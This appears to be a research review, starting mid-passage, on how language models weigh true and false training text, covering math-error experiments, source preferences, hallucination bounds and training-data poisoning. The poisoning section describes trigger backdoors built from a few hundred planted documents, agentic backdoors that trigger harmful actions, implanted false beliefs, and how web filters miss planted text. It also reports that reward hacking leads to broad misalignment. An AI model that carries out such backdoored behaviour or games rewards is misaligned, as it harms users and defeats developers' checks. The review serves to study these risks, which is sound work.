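share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(possible errors)].

The sum covers every error the program generating the data could have made on that problem. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that matched their frequencies would have a share of 50%. A second corpus included each problem only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, and a share of 50% also means no preference there.

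| Parameters | Random errors, each problem solved both ways | Random errors, each problem solved once | False rule, each problem solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave correct solutions about nine percentage points more often than their frequency would justify. Correct solutions had no advantage when the errors followed a consistent false rule, and their share on the main corpus was then between 43.5% and 48.8%. Length may explain some of the shortfall from 50%, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and longer text tends to have a lower probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7–49.3%.

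A model that hasn't learned the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, even if it has never seen one in training, so the low shares for small models do not show a preference for errors. In a related control without any wrong solutions, the smallest model's share was 64.1%, when it should have been 100%. The 86-million-parameter model reached 99.7%.

Log loss does not reward the nine-point advantage either, since the loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the data. At a share of 59%, the model has an excess loss of about 0.016 nats for each choice between right and wrong. The advantage must therefore come from how an imperfect model generalises. A correct rule works on every problem, while a random error gives the model little it can use on the next one.

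Krestnikov interprets this as a preference for whatever compresses the data best, because a few rules take less space to describe than thousands of separate errors. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't measure compression inside the model. A math solution with a random slip and one that follows a false rule both equate expressions that aren't equal. Only the random slips lost probability, so the models were responding to how predictable an error was rather than to the contradiction in it.

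When wrong solutions followed a single false rule, the model's preference depended heavily on how common they were. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. A model can therefore prefer a false claim that many documents repeat consistently, simply because it is more common than the true one.

### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerated the advantage

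An earlier version of the work relied on pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model scored the correct solution better than one particular wrong solution. Pair accuracy was 83.1% for random errors at equal frequency, which seems to show a strong preference for the truth.

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of five possible errors 10%. It has no overall preference for the correct answer over errors, and plain sampling would produce an error half of the time. But the correct answer is five times as likely as any single error, so pair accuracy would be 100%. If only one error were possible, it would also have a probability of 50%, and the correct answer would have no advantage.

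On the main corpus, the 86-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 87.4%. That is about 37 points above 50%, four times the nine-point margin for its share of probability. Smaller models had pair accuracies of 72% or more even though their shares were below 50%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference exists at every model size.

He also withdrew a claim that correct answers gain more of an advantage as the false system becomes more complicated. In the earlier version, pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 88.3% when the data mixed ten, but correct solutions' share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The model couldn't predict which of the ten rules would apply, so it divided its probability among them, and the correct solution was more likely to outscore any single error. Another experiment made a false rule more complicated by increasing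 the number of constants in it from one to 64. For the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share against the one error in the data rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors fell slightly, to 51.3%.

The 55.6% result is an exception to the main finding because it shows a modest preference for correct solutions over a single consistent false rule. It isn't clear why models disfavoured this rule but not others. The third withdrawn claim was that consistent errors push correct answers below chance, but that drop turned out to be an effect of length.

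These corrections matter when someone compares a true statement with one false alternative and treats the result as evidence of a preference for truth. The true statement may be more probable because the false alternatives share the remaining probability.

### Errors with a learnable pattern

Random errors differ from a consistent false rule in several ways, so Krestnikov tried to isolate predictability. In a new set of multiplication problems, the wrong answer was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten entries. In the learnable version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which entry to use. The larger models in this test, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, used a more recent architecture called Qwen3. The results below come from solutions of equal length:

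| How the data choose an error | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| From the table, using one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the table entry was chosen from the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the shares were 47.6–49.2%. When the choice depended on all the numbers in a way the models never learned, the shares were 53.2–56.1%, close to those for random errors. The correct answer's advantage thus disappeared as the errors became more predictable, and it showed no sign of growing with model size within this range.

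The reason the share fell below 50% for the one-digit pattern is less clear. The models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the error that the table selected, so they hadn't switched to the false answer. Together, the two results imply that the 474-million-parameter model gave very roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the selected error and the remaining third to other errors. The pattern may have moved the model towards the false system, or only made it less confident in the correct answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the learnable and random versions contained different problems.

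Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can also make a small difference in probability look larger. The correct continuation can be the single most probable one even when the errors together are more probable. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of problems correctly after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. This larger gap is a real difference in what the models write, but it doesn't measure how much probability they give to correct solutions.

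It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary language models. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, and its largest models were trained on less than half of their corpus. Architecture may also matter. In the experiment with multiplication problems, a 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design had a share of 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3 model of about the same size.

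Most of the evidence is about mathematics, where researchers can list every error the generator could produce. In a test on Wikipedia text, a false paragraph with each name consistently replaced did about as well as the original. For random replacements, there were too many possible alternatives to properly measure the true name's share of the probability. Even a model trained on unaltered text gave the true name only 5.6%, because most of the probability was spread across about 2,800 false names.

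These experiments also measure which answer a model gives, not whether it keeps to that answer. They provide no evidence that a model trained on both versions would start a solution with the correct rule and then switch to the false one.

### Choosing between conflicting sources

Unlike these mathematical problems, real documents contain clues about their source, and models trained on conflicting documents respond to these clues. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. Each set appeared in five biographies, with one style for the first set and another for the second. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B further on all the biographies, using next-token prediction, and measured which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability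 to.

| Style compared with the alternative | How often the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |

Each fact had one rival that was equally common in the data, so the problem of divided probability doesn't arise here. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the prompt. The preference was also stronger in larger Pythia models. But the novel's version still had the higher probability for about 36% of facts.

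Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style if its claims usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and added neutral documents that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model had almost no preference when support was equal, but clearly favoured the better-supported group when it had nine supporting documents and the other had one. It did so even for people for whom neither group had supporting evidence. The same method could remove the preference for newspaper style over novels, or reverse it by making the novels agree with most of the other documents.

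A model can therefore learn to give more weight to a source because other documents tend to agree with it. This helps when accurate sources agree with each other and inaccurate ones make different mistakes, but it favours inaccurate sources if they agree with each other. The experiments used fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so they don't show that pretraining produced the original preferences in this way.

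The reliability of a source can also affect how much a model later learns from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used random strings as aliases for famous people. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while other documents contained questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings as a tag, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

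In the second stage of training, the model saw only new definitions, without questions or answers about them. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text. The effect was small, and it disappeared when the tag was unrelated to whether a definition was correct. It first became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters.

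Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation for the effect. Training may align the parameter updates from reliable definitions with those from the matching questions, so that learning a definition also improves the answers. Puzzlingly, when asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The data were also highly artificial, and it is unknown how much this kind of learning matters in ordinary pretraining.

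Documents can also disagree within a single prompt, for example when a search tool supplies several web pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on such conflicts, using invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, even though the repetition added no new evidence. A method designed to correct this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

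## Training on text planted to mislead or disrupt

The contradictions in Wikipedia are mostly accidents, but people can also publish text intended to make models write nonsense or repeat a falsehood. Log loss doesn't protect against this, because it rewards a model for predicting planted text just as it does for any other text.

Suppose the invented word "zorvane" appears in a few hundred documents, always followed by random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that gives every token equal probability there has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, the lowest possible average. A model that predicts ordinary English might give a typical random token a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of 20.7 nats. Predicting random tokens therefore lowers the loss by 9.9 nats per token, or about 990 nats over 100 tokens, whereas learning that Anna's brother is Tom lowered it by less than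 four.

Since "zorvane" appears nowhere else, no other document trains the model to predict English after it. Such documents are rare in the data, so a perfect model would rarely write one unprompted, but it would write nonsense nearly every time a prompt ended with "zorvane". Researchers call a hidden response like this a backdoor, and they call the word or phrase that sets it off a trigger.

### A few hundred documents

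Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor of this kind. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

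The researchers then had each model continue passages of ordinary text by plain sampling, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. Perplexity can miss repetition loops, but it detects random gibberish well.

With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the backdoor didn't work with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

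The experiment tested only three quantities of planted documents, so the number needed to create a backdoor could have roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models without the results showing it. But the backdoors appeared at similar points in training at every model size, which makes it less likely that the number depends strongly on size.

The planted pattern makes up 0.00016% of the tokens, so ignoring it would raise the average loss by less than 0.00002 nats per token. That is less than a tenth of the increase for the forgetful model in the earlier example, which recalled distant facts 95% of the time. A model can evidently learn a pattern that has almost no effect on the average loss, at least if the pattern is simple, each example has a very high loss, and no other text conflicts with it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may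 make up for the extra clean text.

The same pattern also appeared when the planted text taught a model to switch languages instead of producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended much more on how many planted examples the model had seen than on their share of the data.

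### False claims in fluent prose

Training on planted gibberish makes a model produce incoherent text only after the trigger appears. A planted falsehood can affect the answers given to anyone who asks about the subject, and those answers can still be coherent.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted conversations that consistently gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison or favoured one product over another. The models were still biased towards the planted answers after post-training, including on questions they hadn't seen. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas has an area of 121,500 square miles and California 126,500. Texas is in fact much larger, but the invented figures agree with the planted claim that California is larger. Minimising log loss does not lead a model to reject such a claim if the data repeat it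 consistently, as Krestnikov found for most of the false mathematical rules he tested.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how far a false belief spreads. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then used the next-token loss to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

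One false claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but the answers should change if the model relies on it. The models generally applied the false claims in such tasks, except for the most implausible claims.

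The models also mostly kept these beliefs when challenged. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles reduced its belief only slightly. Belief in most claims persisted through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test with Qwen3-32B, which sometimes considered both baking temperatures and still chose 450°F.

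Stating the falsehood in the prompt had a weaker effect. Models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that matched facts listed in its prompt, so that it would treat such facts as true. The paper reports that this worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model still abandoned the beliefs in longer conversations.

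These experiments used far more text about each claim than someone could easily plant in a web-scale corpus, so they are better evidence about what an implanted belief does than about how easy it is to implant one.

### Where a false claim meets existing knowledge

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how much they conflicted with what the model already knew. In a separate test on a smaller model, they trained linear classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements by looking at the model's internal state:

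| Kind of claim | Example | Could the classifiers identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the original training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
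| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A difference in the internal state doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have detected that difference in wording.

The model trained on the false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called it false. The original training data contain much physics that depends on the inverse square law, and the new documents probably did not erase what the model had learned from it. As with the two historians, the model may have kept both accounts and used one or the other depending on the prompt. Each answer could then be coherent even though the answers contradict each other.

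Similarly, training on false documents can change a model's decisions without changing its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on such documents and tested them with direct questions and in a game where the score depends on using the facts. For some facts, the models still answered the direct questions correctly, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer. Training on truthful corrections restored the models' answers but not their decisions.

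Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training on synthetic documents could add new associations predictably but had trouble overriding an existing one. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. To try to break this link, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking more favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it.

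### Is the damage confined to the trigger?

For backdoors that produce gibberish, the evidence mostly supports the view that the backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, so ordinary output stays coherent. When prompts lacked the trigger, Zhang and colleagues could not use perplexity to distinguish the output of their poisoned models from that of clean ones. A developer who tests a model on ordinary prompts is therefore unlikely to notice the backdoor.

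Models don't always separate planted text from clean text perfectly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits scaling laws to how planted text, such as gibberish, affects a model's perplexity on clean text. A perfect model would learn to recognise the planted documents and predict clean text just as well as before, but a real model has limited capacity and may confuse the two kinds of text.

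A trigger also provides less protection the more often it occurs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted rules that made a model take a harmful action when a trigger was present. On prompts without the trigger, the model took this action in at most 0.06% of samples. But one of the triggers was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request, so a user could set it off with no attacker involved.

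### Later training

Another reply is that post-training will remove whatever was planted earlier, but the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues put their models through supervised finetuning and preference tuning on clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were planted, the models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, and the effect remained measurable at 0.001%.

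A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not survive in the same way. With the trigger present, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent increase in unsafe answers, although the models often produced degenerate text. Post-training included many similar harmful requests followed by safe responses. But the clean data had no examples of the gibberish trigger followed by sensible text, so training could not directly correct what the models predicted after it.

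Even without such examples, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Hu and colleagues post-trained their models using supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, about 92% of prompts with the more effective trigger produced the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts. This figure hardly changed between stages. With the other trigger, it was between 10% and 14%. Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers. Documents that stated the rule in prose had a stronger effect than examples of the behaviour, possibly because the model learned the rule as a fact that it could apply in new situations.

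In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the effect of size went the other way. Their planted text favoured one company over a competitor and used no trigger. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were planted:

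| Parameters | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. One possible explanation for the difference is that finetuning on ordinary questions and answers changes how a model answers other ordinary questions but not how it responds to a rare trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the planted preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived post-training without a trigger. The studies also used different models, training data and measures, so it is unclear how persistence changes with model size.

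Planted text can have a lasting effect even if it isn't malicious. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining a model on documents about how AI systems behave influenced its behaviour even after post-training. Further finetuning on harmless data did not undo the effect.

### What filters catch

Developers filter web text before training on it, which should remove some planted documents. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through an open set of filters. About 5.5% of the pages from which the planted text had been successfully extracted survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds and barely distinguished between them.

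Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before using them for training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. We would expect this from a model that is good at producing fluent text, since it can improve the wording of a false claim without correcting it.

Filters that score the quality of writing can even rate planted text above ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested one such filter on text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies material meant to corrupt AI training data. The filter scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold for inclusion, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Filtering by perplexity caught some documents with a rare-word trigger, but published pipelines leave that step out. Perplexity filtering would also do little against a false date in a well-written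 article, because the wrong year can be as predictable as the right one.

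## Why consistent text can still be false

A model can write false dates even if nobody deliberately added any to its training data. Suppose a base model continues the sentence "Edith Marlow, a schoolteacher from Leeds, was born on", and her birthday is not in its training data. In real text a date nearly always follows these words, so the model puts almost all of its probability on dates, roughly 1/365 on each day of the year. The date it draws will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

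The wrong date doesn't contradict the text around it. If the model draws 12 March, it can go on to describe a party every March, and the biography will be consistent. Log loss discourages a later sentence that moves the party to July. It would also penalise the guess, with a loss of ln 365 (5.9 nats) on the date, if the training data included a real biography of Edith. They don't, so the optimiser never receives this signal.

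Training even discourages the model from withholding an answer it doesn't know. In the training data, a date follows "was born on" even when the model has not seen the person before. A model that gave dates a total probability of only 1% there would have a loss 4.6 nats higher than one that spread all of its probability over dates. The model therefore learns to produce a date, whether or not it has learned the right one.

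### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a model must invent arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as a birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their result doesn't cover systematic facts. For example, a model can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen those two numbers together.

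The calculation needs an estimate of how many facts the training data lack. Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the data contain ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one about each of three local residents'. If we remove any one statement about Einstein or Curie, the other nine still contain the same fact, but this isn't true of the three statements about residents. Since three of the ten statements give a birthday that the other nine lack, about 30% of further statements from the same source should give birthdays that the data lack. This estimate is very rough with only ten statements, but its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of statements.

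The number of facts seen once therefore gives an estimate of the number never seen. The model may remember the three residents' birthdays correctly.

The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model is about equally likely to generate. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches the group's share of real text. In the example, a calibrated model could give 70% of its probability to the five birthdays it has seen and 30% to birthdays it hasn't. It can't tell which of the unseen birthdays are right, so about 29.9% of its statements will be false.

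A model that only repeated the five known birthdays would write nothing false. But it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 70% of real text, a miscalibration of 0.3. The general result allows for this. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n. C is the miscalibration, and F/H is the ratio of true statements to equally plausible false ones. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all of these facts are true, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity.

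The third term makes this version of little use for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so 300F/H is 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless M is higher than that. It works better for statements about who ate what, where and when, because there are far more false statements for each true one.

M is small for many kinds of fact. For example, the title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as indexes and the authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason they still do. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a source document in its prompt, because comparing the output with the document would reveal the mistake. The same reasoning applies when a model contradicts its own earlier text, since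 the output can be compared with that text too.

### From judging statements to writing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts, answers such as "I don't know", and other kinds of error. They did this by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. In a test for the second task, half the statements come from real text and are all valid, and the other half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can take this test by classifying a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.

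Suppose that it wrongly classes a fraction a of the errors as valid. There are a|E| of these and each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a total probability of at least a. Suppose also that it wrongly classes a fraction b of the real text as errors. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, it gives a total probability of b to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest must be errors. The misclassification rate on the test is (a + b)/2, so

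error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold, meaning the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. When there are prompts, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

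The inequality is almost tight in the example of Edith's birthday. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. This is correct for all the false dates but wrong for the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. With δ at zero, the bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

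The inequality also covers a simple failure to stay consistent. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model's prediction depends only on "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "He" and "She" are equally common, the model is wrong at least half of the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can bring this error rate close to zero. Using context better wouldn't help with Edith's birthday, because the date isn't in the context.

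For arbitrary facts, a second theorem replaces the misclassification rate with the share of facts seen once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the corrections, which are small only when there are many examples. For a calibrated model with s = 20% and m = 364, the formula gives:

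| Training examples about birthdays | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mention them, so it does not imply that the model is wrong about 20% of all people. Users will see many more errors if they ask mostly about obscure people, and probably none if they ask about Einstein. For a large N, the bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is approximately s.

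All of this applies to any model that fits the distribution of text closely enough, including one that produces a whole document in a single step instead of predicting one token at a time.

### How much the assumptions matter

The result is stronger because it assumes error-free training data. Real data contain errors, and a model can learn those too, including errors that consistently follow a false rule. A model trained on real data should therefore hallucinate more than the bound requires.

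Calibration is the most important assumption. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that base models should roughly satisfy it. If δ were not zero, the model could lower its log loss just by rescaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold, and training would normally make such a simple improvement. They also point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Choosing among four letters is quite different from writing free text, though, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration in their sense may be impossible to measure for many models.

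Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements that each listed two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As M, the share of facts seen once, rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It was well below M because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows. The simple rule that the hallucination rate equals M would overstate hallucination in models like these by a factor of two.

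They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. When they repeated 5% of a set of invented biographies ten times at the end of fine-tuning the transformer T5-Small, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions barely changed, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

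The results were weaker for two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the end of training increased hallucination in these models, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might produce the repeated facts where they don't belong. The experiments support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they don't provide a remedy for large models.

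Regularity is the assumption that fits science worst. It treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, so if true statements are extremely rare, a model has almost no chance of stating a new truth. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues replace it with a set of candidate statements that the data make plausible but don't settle, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). If each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected number of discoveries per false candidate lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, a model would make between one discovery for every nine false statements and three for every seven.

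Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted how many proposals exactly matched results that postdate the training data. Models produced more matches when a higher share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A model can therefore write some true statements that aren't in its data, at least in fields where known facts make others more likely. This doesn't help with Edith's birthday, because other people's birthdays don't make any one date more likely for her.

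### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Neither does a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Their bound applies only to models that fit the distribution of text well, which these two systems do not.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem for a base model. The theorem about arbitrary facts already covers training data that contains such answers. In ordinary documents, these answers reflect what the writer didn't know, but the model would need to learn when it doesn't know something itself. If one writer in ten declines to give a certain birthday, a calibrated model will also decline about one time in ten and give a date, right or wrong, the rest of the time.

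Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all the questions and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines, but its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is slightly lower.

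### Errors about facts the model has learned

Language models can hallucinate even when they have learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. In a simplified example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the final fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model that strongly associates relativity with Einstein may pick him despite the "not".

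The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, with two further questions for each pair. None of the models could search the web.

| Model | Errors, all questions | Errors when both facts were known | Errors with both profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
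| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0% |

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors were on questions for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's low rate may be misleading, because the researchers used Gemini to help write the questions.

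The errors nearly vanished when the prompt contained profiles of both scientists. This fits the argument that prediction rewards agreement with the preceding text. The models almost always used the decisive fact when it was in the context, but did so less reliably when they had to recall it.

A model can still answer incorrectly when the prompt contains the facts it needs. A second test used 500 everyday questions in which the prompt rules out the tempting answer. In the example that motivated the test, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

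Hu and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to associations that are frequent in the training data and outweigh the evidence in the prompt. Their proof of this is not very informative, because it assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change their relative probability. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results. They suggest that the relevant associations are between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

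### What a second sample reveals

When a model has learned a fact, one answer has most of the probability and repeated samples agree. If the model has to invent an answer, such as Edith's birthday, the probability is spread over many answers. With all 365 dates equally likely, two samples would agree only once in 365 tries on average. Each sample can still be coherent if it uses the same date throughout.

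Detectors use this difference. The resampled sentences of Mündler and colleagues are one example. Semantic entropy, the method in the 2024 *Nature* paper on confabulation, uses several full answers. It groups together those that mean the same, so that "born in Leeds" and "a native of Leeds" count as one answer, and computes

−Σ p(g) ln p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If ten answers all name Leeds, the result is zero. If eight name Leeds and two name York, it is 0.50, and if all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is inventing the answer, although it can also mean that a question has several correct answers.

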